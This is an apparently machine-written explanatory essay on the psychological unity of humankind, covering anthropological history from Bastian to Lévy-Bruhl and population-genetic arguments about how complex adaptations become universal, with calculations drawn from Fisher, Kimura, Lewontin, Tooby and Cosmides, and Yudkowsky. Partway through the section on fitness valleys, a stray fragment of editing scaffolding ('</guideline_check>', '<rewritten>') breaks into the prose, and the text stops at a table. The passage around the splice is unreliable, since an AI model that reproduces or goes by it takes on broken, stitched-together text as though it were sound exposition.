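# The psychological unity of humankind: why complex mental adaptations are shared by all humans, and what follows for values

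## What psychological unity means and where the idea came from

The psychological unity of humankind is the claim that all humans have the same basic mental design, despite differences in culture and genes. Nineteenth-century anthropologists called it psychic unity and used it to explain why peoples who had never met told similar stories and kept similar customs. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, support the claim by arguing that a mental mechanism has to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species if many cooperating genes are needed to build it. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides put that argument in its standard form in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used it in 2008 to explain why people expect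 every mind to want what humans want.

### What the claim covers

The claim of psychological unity is about functional design, which means the parts of a mechanism and how they work together, as opposed to their size, strength or threshold. Human stomachs vary in size and shape, but they all have the same basic layout and do the same job. Tooby and Cosmides think of mental mechanisms in the same way. For example, all humans might have a mechanism that regulates aggression, with genetic differences that lower its threshold in some people and make them quicker to anger. This is quantitative variation within one design, and the claim of unity allows any amount of it. A counterexample would be a person whose anger had wholly different triggers and worked through different steps.

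Psychological unity is compatible with differences in behaviour and belief. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology, the evolved mechanisms and developmental programmes, from the manifest psychology that an observer sees. The same mechanisms produce different behaviour in different circumstances. How an animal can respond to its surroundings also depends on its evolved programmes. A change of diet turns a female ant into a worker or a queen, but it cannot turn her into another kind of animal. Tooby and Cosmides make the same point about human learning. If girls learn how to behave by watching their mothers, they must already have something that makes them copy the mother rather than the father.

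So strong cultural influence is not evidence against a shared design. But this also means that variety in human customs can't count for or against unity until someone specifies the shared mechanism and what it should produce in given conditions.

Psychological unity has two limits. Males and females differ in coordinated ways, as do infants and adults, and Tooby and Cosmides count these as distinct designs within the species. Injury or a harmful mutation can also stop any mechanism from developing, so careful writers say that "nearly all" humans share these mechanisms.

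### The genetic vocabulary

A gene is a stretch of DNA, typically one that contains instructions for making a protein, and its place on the chromosome is its locus. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Different versions of the same gene are called alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in a population. For example, if a thousand people carry two copies each, an allele that makes up five hundred of those two thousand copies has a frequency of 25%.

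A new allele starts as a mutation, usually in a single copy. Chance and natural selection then change its frequency. Most new alleles disappear, but a few replace all the others at their locus and reach a frequency of 100%, which is called fixation. When two or more alleles persist in a population, the locus is polymorphic, and the variation is called a polymorphism.

Selection tends to end polymorphism, because the better allele replaces the worse. Balancing selection instead maintains several alleles, for instance because each does better when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of predators that learn to look for the most common colour of their prey. Prey of a rare colour survive more often, so that colour becomes more common, and the advantage then passes to another colour.

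In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene, so the child receives a combination that neither parent had. This reshuffling is called recombination. Genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, which geneticists call linkage, while genes on different chromosomes are separated about half the time. A single allele can therefore spread through a whole population, but any particular combination of alleles scattered across the genome keeps breaking up.

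An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce. It need not be useful today or make anyone happy. Many features of an organism are not adaptations. For example, selection favoured bone for its rigidity, and its white colour is a by-product. A complex adaptation has many interdependent parts and needs many genes to develop.

### Inherited is not the same as heritable

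Much confusion about human nature comes from mixing up inheritance and heritability. In everyday speech, a trait is inherited if it develops because of information in the genes. Heritability is the share of the *differences* between individuals in a population that is due to genetic differences. In the simplest notation, it is V(G)/V(P), the genetic variance divided by the total variance in the trait.

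Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the gap with legs. Human genes specify two legs, yet the heritability of leg number is about zero, because almost everyone is born with two and there is almost no variation for genetic differences to explain. The same is true of having a prefrontal cortex, an immune system or the capacity for language.

The example also shows how a trait loses its heritability. Selection requires heritable differences, but it also removes them. Once the better allele reaches fixation, everyone has it, and the trait it supports is no longer heritable, though it is still genetic. Critics of evolutionary psychology had demanded that anyone who calls a trait an adaptation first show that it is heritable. Tooby and Cosmides reply that this demand confuses the heritable variation that evolution starts with and the shared adaptations it produces.

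They go further and treat high heritability as a sign that a trait is probably *not* an adaptation, unless balancing selection is at work. That is a rule of thumb, much less secure than the point about legs, which is enough to show why twin and family studies don't test whether humans share a common design. Those studies measure the sources of differences between people.

### Elementary ideas, and a different kind of mind

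Adolf Bastian (1826–1905) made psychic unity a doctrine of anthropology. He was a German ship's doctor who spent some twenty-five years travelling and became the first director of Berlin's ethnological museum. He held that every human mind inherits the same "elementary ideas", which arise from the physiology of the species, and that geography and history shape them into the "folk ideas" of each people. For evidence, he collected customs and beliefs from as many places as he could, looked for patterns that recurred across regions, and took their common core to be elementary.

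But customs also recur because people borrow them. Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind*, a short reference entry, describes a long controversy over whether shared biology or cultural diffusion explains the similarities. It adds that anthropologists now generally accept the doctrine but no longer build much theory on it. Bastian also had no explanation for how humans came to share a physiology, because he rejected Darwin's theory of evolution.

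Charles Darwin explained the similarity of human minds by common descent. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he recalled how many small traits of character in the Fuegians he had lived with aboard the *Beagle* had shown him that their minds were like his own. In the same passage, he also wrote that the races differed mentally. A year later, in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals*, he took the similarity of facial expressions around the world as further evidence that human minds are closely alike. Common ancestry explains why two peoples would resemble each other, but not how far they may have diverged since.

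Franz Boas, who worked under Bastian in Berlin before he founded the American school of anthropology, used the idea to argue against the ranking of races. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911) he examined the mental defects that travellers reported in "primitive" people and looked for a simpler explanation of each. To the claim that such people could not restrain their impulses, he replied that Inuit communities on the edge of starvation left the seals on the ice alone because a religious rule forbade them to hunt. He also argued that race, language and culture vary independently, so a civilisation's achievements do not measure its people's inborn ability. These arguments were strong evidence against the ranking but only indirect evidence for a common design, because they removed reasons for believing in deep differences but did little to identify the common mechanisms.

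The best-known dissent came from the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. In *How Natives Think* (1910), he distinguished a "primitive" mentality from a modern one. He held that the primitive mind does not separate the supernatural from the real, and that it tolerates contradiction through what he called participation, in which a thing is at once itself and something else. His famous example was the Bororo of Brazil, who had reportedly told a German explorer that they were red parrots. Lévy-Bruhl did no fieldwork and relied on the reports of travellers and missionaries, which mostly recorded what a people collectively professed. Such professed beliefs are poor evidence of how people reason in practical tasks such as tracking an animal. He also attributed the difference to society rather than race, so even the strongest version of his thesis concerned manifest psychology. In notebooks published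 in 1949, ten years after his death, he moved much closer to Bastian's view, observing that non-logical thinking was common in modern societies too, for instance among gamblers.

### Selection for educability

By the 1940s geneticists had a working theory of natural selection, so people could ask about psychological unity in a new way. People in different regions differ in skin colour, hair and nose shape, probably because selection acted differently in different places. Why would selection not have made their minds differ too?

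The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu offered an answer in *Natural Selection and the Mental Capacities of Mankind* (1947). They described two ways a species can adapt. A species that ranges from sea level to high mountains may split into races, each with blood suited to its altitude. Or selection may favour a genetic make-up that lets each individual adjust its blood to the air it breathes. Fixed traits suit a stable environment, while plastic traits suit a changeable one. The human environment is above all social and has changed fast from the beginning, so selection among humans favoured plasticity. It especially favoured what Dobzhansky and Montagu called educability, the ability to profit from experience and teaching.

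They then extended the argument from individuals to peoples. The best skin colour depends on where one lives, but sound judgement and an ability to get along with others are useful in practically every society. They also thought that no society had stayed rigid enough for long enough to breed separate types for its ranks. Selection has therefore favoured the same mental traits everywhere. They concluded that genetic differences in personality, particularly those between races, are probably minor compared with the plasticity that everyone shares.

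Dobzhansky and Montagu had little hard evidence. They pointed to early fossil humans, whose brains were at least roughly like modern ones, and to the workmanship of old stone tools, such as those from Swanscombe in England, which they dated to several hundred thousand years ago. These finds suggest that the essentials of the human mind are old, but they don't show which people had more children in each society. The claim that all societies rewarded the same qualities rested on general knowledge of human life. Dobzhansky and Montagu acknowledged this, writing that investigation, not speculation, would settle whether populations differ in average mental make-up. They expected genetic variation in mental capacities to exist.

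Montagu and Dobzhansky later diverged. Montagu argued in 1972 that selection had worked only on general adaptability, so no population could have evolved special abilities of its own (the passage is reproduced in Hawks's *Notes on Ashley Montagu, recent human evolution, and human equality*). Dobzhansky (1973) still described plasticity as characteristic of the species, produced by perhaps two million years of selection, but he also stressed that people with different genetic endowments often do best in different occupations.

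Even if the 1947 argument is correct, it supports only part of the claim of psychological unity. It concerns the direction of selection on one broad capacity, and it gives a reason to expect similar averages among peoples but doesn't explain why two neighbours should have minds built the same way. A capacity to learn also needs machinery, as the example of the girl and her mother shows, and the term "educability" doesn't describe that machinery.

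### Abundant variation

At the time, nobody knew how much genetic variation a population contains. Hermann Muller held the classical view, that nearly everybody carries the same normal allele at nearly every locus, along with some rare harmful mutations. Dobzhansky defended the balance view, that balancing selection keeps several alleles common at many loci. A single human design fits Muller's view much better than Dobzhansky's.

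The first broad measurements came in 1966, when Richard Lewontin and John Hubby reported on wild fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in *A Molecular Approach to the Study of Genic Heterozygosity in Natural Populations*. They used gel electrophoresis, in which an electric field draws proteins through a gel and versions with different charges travel at different speeds. Their survey was new because they chose proteins for which laboratory tests existed, without regard to whether the proteins were known to vary, and so got a roughly fair sample of the genes.

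*Hubby and Lewontin on Protein Variation in Natural Populations* (Charlesworth, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results. Hubby and Lewontin found more than one allele at 9 of 18 loci among 43 strains of fly. In an average population about 30% of loci were polymorphic, and an average fly carried two different alleles at about 12% of loci. Dietrich and Aronson (2004) give Hubby and Lewontin's estimate for the genome as 39% of loci. Harry Harris independently found similar variation in human enzymes in the same year as Hubby and Lewontin's work.

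Electrophoresis misses many changes that leave a protein's charge alone, so there was more variation than it detected. More sensitive versions of the test later found up to six times more alleles at loci already known to vary. But Charlesworth and colleagues also report that the fly loci that had looked uniform stayed uniform under the better tests, and that the structural proteins of cells varied much less than the soluble ones researchers had been measuring.

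This was awkward for the idea of psychological unity, because if each person has a unique combination of genes, and genes direct the building of the brain, it is not obvious why all humans should have the same kind of mind. Lewontin and Hubby declined to say what maintained the variation they had found. Tooby and Cosmides open their paper by asking whether a universal human nature is compatible with such variation.

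Lewontin then asked how human variation divides between and within groups. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, gathered published allele frequencies for 17 genes, most of them for blood groups and blood proteins, and sorted the world's populations into seven conventional "races". He measured diversity at each locus as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th allele. H is zero when there is only one allele and, for two alleles, reaches 1 when they are equally common. Pooling two populations with different frequencies always raises it, and the size of the rise shows how much the grouping matters. For haptoglobin, a blood protein, H averaged 0.888 within single populations, 0.938 within races and 0.994 in the species as a whole. Dividing 0.888 by 0.994 gives 89% of the diversity within populations. The step up from population to race adds about 5%, and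 the step from race to species about 6%.

Averaged over the genes, 85.4% of the diversity was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. The share within populations ranged from 63.6% to 99.7% for individual genes. Lewontin gave small, isolated peoples the same weight as large nations, which he said understated the share within populations. Winther (2021), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, recalculated the shares, found slips for every gene, and got 86%, 7% and 7%. Later work on DNA confirmed the general result, and the 85% figure had long been a sound bite by the time Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg published *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity* (2022).

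The number is an average over genes taken one at a time. It doesn't mean that populations are indistinguishable, because small differences in frequency at many genes, taken together, are enough to place most people by ancestry. It also doesn't directly support psychological unity. It makes a deep division between populations less likely, but most of the variation is between people within the same population, and a difference in mental design between them would refute unity just as surely.

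Researchers have since moved from comparing a handful of blood proteins to sequencing whole genomes. Before anyone had sequenced a human genome, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that people's DNA sequences were more than 99.99% alike. *Self-reported race/ethnicity in the age of genomic research* gives the figure that later became familiar, 99.9%. *A survey of genome-wide association studies, polygenic scores and UK Biobank* reports that the 1000 Genomes Project sequenced 2,504 people from 26 populations and found that each person differed from a standard reference genome at between 4.1 and 5.0 million sites.

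The newest counts are higher because older methods missed long insertions, deletions and duplications. *A high-resolution human pangenome structural variant resource for improved disease association* (Lin, Gustafson and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compared 293 nearly complete genomes with a reference genome. The median person of African ancestry differed from the reference at 5.6 million single letters, and the median person of other ancestry at 4.4 million. Single-letter changes and very short insertions and deletions make up 99% of the separate differences, but longer changes account for 88% of the DNA letters involved. Altogether, the differences cover about 86 million letters per person of African ancestry and 74 million per person of other ancestry, which is between one and three per cent of the genome, depending on whether one divides by one set of chromosomes or both.

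Most of this DNA does not code for protein, and much of the variation in it has no visible effect, so the counts don't measure differences in mental design. They do show how widely people share the common variants. In July 2026 the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, in *HPRC2*, presented 460 sets of human chromosomes that together contain over 99% of the common variation in All of Us, a large American research cohort. As far as common alleles go, each person is genetically unique mostly because of the combination they carry.

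## How a complex adaptation is built one gene at a time

If everyone carries a different combination of common alleles, a mechanism that depends on one particular combination will be rare. Evolutionary biologists avoid this problem by supposing that selection adds the parts of a mechanism one at a time. Each new part improves a design that most of the population already has, so nearly everyone has nearly all of a complex mechanism.

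### Small steps that later become necessary

The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher (1930), in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, gave a geometrical reason why adaptation should proceed by small changes. He represented the best possible form of an organism as one point in space and its present form as another. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. The move is an improvement if it ends inside the sphere centred on the best form and passing through the present one. In three dimensions the chance of this is ½(1 − r/d), where d is the diameter of the sphere. A very small change therefore has an almost even chance of helping, and the chance falls steadily as r increases, reaching zero when r equals d.

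A real organ has to fit its circumstances in far more than three respects. When the number of dimensions n is large, the chance that a mutation of size r is an improvement falls to about one in six when r is only d/√n, and to about 2% at twice that size. Fisher compared this to a microscope in focus, where a large random shift of a lens nearly always blurs the image, while a minute shift is about as likely to sharpen it as to blur it. His model is too simple in treating all directions of change as equally likely, because a mutation that lengthens a bone may also lengthen the muscles around it.

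Tooby and Cosmides make a similar point about engines. An engine still runs with a radiator hose of another colour or a part that works slightly better or worse than usual. If someone radically redesigns one part, the engine won't run unless other parts change to match. Engineers can make all the matching changes at once, but mutations are random, so Tooby and Cosmides expect matching changes to arise together "very rarely or never".

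A living mechanism can evolve one part at a time and still end up needing all of them, so interdependence is no evidence that its parts arose together. Hermann Muller explained how this happens in 1918, in a passage reproduced in *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*. A new part is at first useful but not essential. Other parts then change in ways that rely on it, and it becomes essential. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr, quoted in the same article, illustrated the process with two parts. Part A does a job, perhaps badly, and part B improves it. Later A changes so that it no longer works without B.

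### When one gene depends on another

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, describes two genes, A and B, where B has an effect only when A is present. He treats other genes as part of a gene's environment. Just as fur is no advantage in a place that is never cold, B is no advantage in a population without A. He concludes that A must become nearly universal before there is substantial selection for B.

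Suppose gene B gives an advantage s to individuals who have gene A and no advantage to those who don't. If a share p of the population has A, B's average advantage is sp. Yudkowsky used s = 5% in an earlier essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). At that value, B's average advantage is only 0.05% when 1% of the population has A.

This matters most when B is new, because an accident can easily remove its only copy. A new mutation with a small advantage s has about a 2s chance of eventually reaching fixation. For B, that chance is 10% if everyone has A, but 0.1% if one person in a hundred does.

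An average advantage of 0.05% is small, but selection can still act on it. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's formula, which *Fixation of new alleles* sets out, gives the chance of fixation for an allele at frequency x in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene:

(1 − e^(−4Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A new mutation starts at a frequency of x = 1/(2N). If it has no effect on reproduction, its chance of fixation is also 1/(2N), or one in 20,000 for a population of 10,000, a size that geneticists often use for the breeding population of early humans. A chance of 0.1% is twenty times higher. As a rough rule, when the advantage falls below 1/(4N), which is 0.0025% in this population, selection has little effect, and random changes in frequency, known as genetic drift, largely determine whether an allele spreads or disappears.

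B may also do harm in people who lack A, if only by wasting energy on a useless protein. Suppose it costs them c. Its average effect is then

sp − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p exceeds c/(s + c). With s = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/0.06, or about 17%. Selection removes B while fewer people than that have A, and favours it once more do. If a single copy of A is enough, 17% of people have it when its allele frequency is only about 9%.

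So selection for B increases gradually as A becomes more common, unless B has a drawback, in which case selection favors B only after A passes a threshold frequency. A does not have to be nearly universal in either case.

### Six genes at ten per cent

Yudkowsky's other calculation concerns an adaptation with six interdependent parts, each needing one gene. If each gene independently has a frequency of 10%, he writes, the chance of assembling the whole adaptation is one in a million.

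That is correct for a haploid genome, which has one copy of each gene, since 0.1⁶ is one in a million. But humans are diploid, so they have two copies. If one copy of each gene is enough, the chance that a person has a given gene is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the chance of having all six is 0.19⁶, or about one in 21,000. If the adaptation needs both copies of every gene, the chance is one in a trillion.

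The table shows how quickly this changes as the genes become more common. The last column gives the average advantage of people with one of the genes over people without it, assuming that one copy of each gene is enough and that the complete adaptation gives a 5% advantage. The average depends on how often the other five genes are present.

| Frequency of each gene | Haploid genomes with all six | Diploid people with all six | Average advantage of having one of the genes |
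|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 0.0012% |
| 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 460 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 53% | 94% | 4.8% |

Yudkowsky says that genes at 10% will not increase in frequency, and in a population of 10,000 this holds even on the more generous diploid count. At that frequency, a gene's advantage is 0.0012%, which is too small for selection to overcome drift. At 20% the advantage is well above the level needed, and at 50% selection is strong. The difficulty is therefore getting six useless genes to become common in the first place.

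The example also assumes that each gene does nothing without the other five. It is an argument against assembling an adaptation all at once from rare parts, and it doesn't apply to a series of genes that each bring some benefit when they arrive.

### How long each step takes

Even a successful gene needs many generations to spread. Under steady selection, the ratio of the new allele's copies to the old allele's grows by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. In a population of N people that ratio starts at 1 to 2N − 1, and the spread is almost complete when it has reached 2N − 1 to 1. The time this takes is roughly

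(2/s) ln(2N) generations.

For N = 10,000, that is about 400 generations when s = 0.05 and about 2,000 when s = 0.01. At 25 years per generation, these are about 10,000 and 50,000 years. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses N where this formula has 2N, which shortens the times by about 7%. Population size has little effect because it enters only through a logarithm. In a population of a million, Yudkowsky's version gives 2,763 generations for an advantage of 1%.

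A new allele spends most of this time either very rare or almost universal. With s = 0.05, it rises from 10% to 90% frequency in about 90 of the 400 generations, and with s = 0.01, in about 440 of the 2,000. During that period, some people have the newest part and others don't. Yudkowsky describes such variation as a "thin froth" above a deep pool of genes that everyone shares.

If an adaptation needed twenty such steps in succession, each giving a 1% advantage, the spreading alone would take about 40,000 generations, or a million years. But many steps can overlap. Fisher pointed out that in an asexual species, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, because no descendant can inherit both. In a sexual species, both can spread at the same time, and recombination brings them together. He thought that at any moment most chromosomes carried numerous useful mutations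 that were becoming more common. The rule "one gene at a time" therefore applies only to genes that depend on each other, and only approximately.

### Tyler's objection

In a comment on the 2008 essay, Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, objected that B can spread before A is nearly universal. If only 20% of the population has A, and B does no harm without it, selection for B is a fifth as strong as it would be if everyone had A, but B can still spread.

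He is right. If 20% of people have A and s = 0.05, B's average advantage is 1%, and a new copy has about a 2% chance of reaching fixation. B can spread even if it reduces fitness by 1% in people without A, because A's frequency of 20% is just above the threshold of 17%. B's average advantage is then 0.2%. If B reduces their fitness by 2%, the threshold rises to 29% and selection removes B.

The claim that A must become nearly universal first is therefore false. But the objection affects the order of events more than the outcome, because a useful A would not normally stay at 20%. If A itself has an advantage of 5%, it goes from 20% to 90% in about 70 generations. Selection for B grows stronger as A spreads, and both genes end up in nearly everyone.

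New mutations are also rare. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the copying error rate as about one in 100 million per DNA letter per generation. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of each gene, so a particular one-letter change occurs about once in 5,000 generations. If B requires such a change, it will probably first appear long after A has finished spreading. The wait is shorter if the population is larger or if any of several changes would do. There may be no wait if B was already present as a harmless variant before A arose, and Tyler's objection matters most in practice in that case.

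The outcome does change if something holds A at an intermediate frequency. Fisher worked out one way this can happen, in which people with two copies of A, one copy and no copies reproduce in the ratio 5:6:4. Selection then favours A when it is rare and opposes it when it is common, and its frequency settles at two thirds. Other kinds of balancing selection could hold A at 20%.

B could then go to fixation while most people had no use for it. Everyone would carry B, but only those with A would have a working mechanism. More genes could follow B in the same way, producing a complex adaptation that was not universal even though nearly all its genes were. Tyler argues in the essay "Species Unity" that complex adaptations are not necessarily universal, and in his comment he cites blood types and sickle-cell anaemia as examples of balancing selection. Another commenter replied that these are single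 genes rather than complex adaptations. That is true of the examples, but it doesn't answer the general objection, which requires only a single gene in A's position.

### How later genes lock earlier ones in place

Once A is universal, the genes that come to depend on it make it harder to replace. Suppose a new version, A′, does A's original job slightly better, which adds 2% to fitness, but disables B, which adds 5%. People with A′ are about 3% worse off, so selection removes A′. If A′ had appeared before B, it would have spread. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky says that genes on which other genes depend tend to get frozen in place. His example is human genes that control embryonic development and have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

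Muller had described the same process in 1939. He wrote that a character that was once new becomes so involved in the workings of the organism that the organism can no longer lose it safely. In 1918 he had gone further and predicted that very many mutations, perhaps most, would be lethal. But most turned out to be neutral, as Joshua Swamidass remarks in a note to *The Mullerian Two-Step, or Why Behe's "Irreducible Complexity" is silly*. Locking-in preserves what a gene does for the genes that depend on it, but the gene can still change in ways that don't affect that function.

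Fisher discussed a design that stays the same while the genes behind it may vary. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, whatever the length of their necks. He mentioned two sloths as exceptions, one with six and one with nine. He suggested that an extra vertebra would require matching changes in muscles, nerves and blood vessels, and the initial disruption would outweigh a slight advantage.

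He supposed that genes and environment produce a continuous tendency, which development rounds to the nearest whole number, so mammals need not be genetically identical to have the same number of vertebrae. If the tendency averages exactly seven and has a standard deviation of one sixth of a vertebra, only about three individuals in a thousand will have some other number. Selection doesn't act on genetic differences whose effects are rounded away, so these differences can accumulate. If mental mechanisms develop in a similar way, people could share a design without sharing all the alleles that affect it.

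### Combinations whose single steps bring no benefit

The stepwise argument requires each part to be useful, or at least harmless, when it arrives. Some combinations might fail this test. Suppose that parts A and B each raise fitness by 5% when the other is present, but lower it by 1% alone. The pair is better than the existing design, but whichever part arrives first lowers fitness. Population geneticists call this a fitness valley.

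In the simplest model of such a pair, the two genes can balance at intermediate frequencies, but the balance is unstable. With these numbers, it lies where 17% of people have each gene. If both become slightly more common than that, each increases the selection for the other, and both go to fixation. If both become slightly rarer, both disappear. Fisher thought that selection would keep such pairs in a stable balance, making them a source of lasting differences between people, but this needs some further condition, such as an advantage for people who have two different alleles at the same locus. Mutual dependence by itself thus tends towards uniformity, but two new mutations start far below the threshold, where selection acts against each of them.

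Drift can carry a population across a shallow fitness valley. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.001% has about four fifths of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation in a population of 10,000. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 1%, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰.

text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
If the first step has no effect, drift can still spread it through the population, though slowly. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes 4N generations on average, where N is the population size, according to *Evolution 14 how a single mutation spreads everywhere* (2007). For a population of 10,000, that is 40,000 generations. According to the Talk.Origins Archive, drift can add parts to a biological structure without selection. Over a long history it will add many, but it is a poor way to obtain a specific part.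 A particular neutral change of a single DNA letter reaches fixation only about once in 100 million generations, because new copies are rare and nearly all of them are lost.

A population can also cross a valley without the first mutation ever becoming common, if the second occurs in one of its few carriers. Geneticists call this stochastic tunnelling. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% leaves about a hundred copies, counted over all generations, before it dies out. The chance that a particular second mutation occurs in one of those copies is about one in a million. The first mutation arises only once in 5,000 generations, and nine out of ten double mutants are lost by chance. The expected wait is therefore about 50 billion generations. If any of a hundred different mutations would work at each step, the wait falls to about 5 million generations, which is still more than 100 million years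 for humans. Microbes are much more likely to cross such valleys because their populations are vastly larger and their generations shorter.

These figures leave out recombination, which makes the pair less likely to spread when the two genes are far apart. In a stable population, a person with the first working pair has on average 2(1 + s) children. If both mutations lie on the same chromosome and recombination separates them with probability r, each child inherits the pair with probability (1 − r)/2. The carrier therefore has on average (1 + s)(1 − r) children with the pair, and the pair can spread from a single carrier only if this number exceeds 1. For s = 0.05, r must be below about 5%, which in humans usually means that the genes lie within about five million DNA letters of each other. If the genes are on different chromosomes, r is one half, and carriers would need to have more than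 twice as many children as other people for the pair to spread.

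## Why recombination keeps the design uniform: the argument of 1990

The stepwise account explains how one complex design becomes common, but it doesn't rule out a population with two or more rival designs, each built by its own set of genes. Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990 that sexual reproduction prevents this, because recombination would break up the sets in every generation.

### From difficult tasks to shared genes

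Tooby and Cosmides start their argument from the difficulty of ordinary mental tasks. Seeing an object feels effortless, but programmers who tried to make computers see, or move half a dozen blocks around a small area, found that even these tasks required long, intricate procedures. Tooby and Cosmides infer that the human mechanisms for seeing, cooperating or avoiding poisonous food must be complex too.

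The parts of a complex mechanism, such as an engine, depend on one another. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of mental programs, since even a fairly simple one has many processing steps that use each other's results.

Building such a mechanism takes many genes. Even bacteria coordinate sets of more than 50 genes, and Tooby and Cosmides estimated that the human female reproductive system depends on thousands. They had no such count for any mental mechanism, so they inferred a large number from the complexity of the task.

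Sexual reproduction then separates the genes. Suppose that only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs. Each child would inherit half of each parent's genes, and so would have some of the genes for both kinds of organs but a complete set for neither. In fact, men carry nearly all the genes that build a uterus, and a genetic switch determines which organs develop.

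Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a mechanism requiring 50 or 1,000 genes can develop reliably only if every individual has all of them. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote more cautiously that selection usually makes complex adaptations "universal or nearly universal", especially in long-lived species whose populations mix. The cautious wording fits the arithmetic better. If one copy of each of 50 genes is enough, and each gene has a frequency of 98.6%, then 99% of people have all 50. At a frequency of 90%, only 61% do.

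Human anatomy fits the conclusion well. Any page of *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from anywhere in the world, and Tooby and Cosmides say that differences in design begin to appear only at the level of particular enzymes. They argue that the same holds for the mind, because the same evolutionary forces shaped both. For the mind, though, uniformity is a prediction, because nobody can yet inspect a mental mechanism the way a surgeon can inspect a liver.

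### Which differences can last

Tooby and Cosmides sort the variation in any working system into four kinds.

Superficial variation doesn't affect how the system works, just as the colour of a hose doesn't affect how an engine runs. Selection therefore doesn't remove it, and it can last until genetic drift removes it.

Limited functional variation makes one or a few parts work somewhat better or worse and leaves the rest unchanged. Evolution proceeds step by step through such variation. The variation persists where mutation keeps supplying new versions or balancing selection preserves several.

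Disruptive variation stops the system from working. In phenylketonuria, for example, a child with two defective copies of one gene cannot process a common amino acid. Without treatment, this damages the brain. Selection keeps such alleles rare, but mutation continues to produce them.

In radical but coordinated variation, whole sets of parts differ together, so that each set works. Two models of car differ this way, as do two species, or males and females. Only variation of this kind would give two people different mental designs. Species can keep their sets of genes apart because they don't interbreed. Tooby and Cosmides argue that within a species, coordinated differences can last only if everyone carries the genes for all the designs and something else determines which one develops.

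These categories depend on what a difference does, so they are hard to apply to a mechanism that nobody has described. Suppose two people have the same experiences with snakes and only one develops a phobia. Tooby and Cosmides think both people have the same mechanism with different thresholds, but it could also be that one has a mechanism the other lacks. They cite a twin study that found heritable differences in fears, but that result fits either explanation. If the calmer person responded in the same way to a stronger or clearer sign of danger, that would be evidence for a shared mechanism.

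### How quickly gene combinations break up

Population geneticists measure how strongly two alleles go together by comparing their actual joint frequency with the one expected by chance. Let p(A) and p(B) be the frequencies of allele A at one locus and allele B at another, and let P(AB) be the share of gametes (eggs and sperm) that carry both. The association between them is

D = P(AB) − p(A)p(B)

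A person's gametes contain a mixture of genes from that person's mother and father. With probability 1 − r, the copies at the two loci come from the same parent, and A and B occur together as often as they did a generation earlier. With probability r, recombination has combined copies from different parents, and if people mate at random, A and B then occur together only as often as chance predicts. In the next generation, therefore,

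P′(AB) = (1 − r)P(AB) + r p(A)p(B)

Subtracting p(A)p(B) from both sides shows that D shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. After t generations,

D(t) = D(0)(1 − r)^t

For genes on different chromosomes, r is 0.5, so the association halves every generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years, less than 0.1% of it remains. For two genes about a million DNA letters apart, r is roughly 0.01, and the association takes 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, to halve. Humans have only 23 pairs of chromosomes, so 50 genes cannot all be on different chromosomes, but loose linkage only slows this decay.

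The formula leaves out selection, which can create new associations. Stabilising selection, for example, favours people near the middle of the range for a trait. People with too many or too few alleles that raise the trait leave fewer children, so an allele that raises it tends to occur together with others that lower it. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (2024) explains that recombination removes part of this association each generation, and selection has to restore it. Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection, inbreeding or a preference for similar mates may hold a very small number of interacting genes together for a while, but they say that nobody has observed this in humans for as many as 20 genes, let alone 100. Supergenes in other species are the main exception.

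### Two designs and fifty genes

Suppose designs X and Y differ at n unlinked genes, each design needs its own allele at every one of them, and each allele has a frequency of 50%. Once recombination has broken up the associations between alleles at different genes, a gamete carries the complete set for X with probability 0.5ⁿ, and a complete set for either design with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ.

The effect on people depends on how the two copies of each gene interact. The strictest assumption is that a person needs two complete sets of the same design. A less strict assumption is that the X alleles are dominant, so one copy at each locus is enough for X, while Y still needs two.

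| Genes that differ | Gametes with a complete set | People with two complete sets of one design | People with a working design if X is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 0.05% | 18% |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

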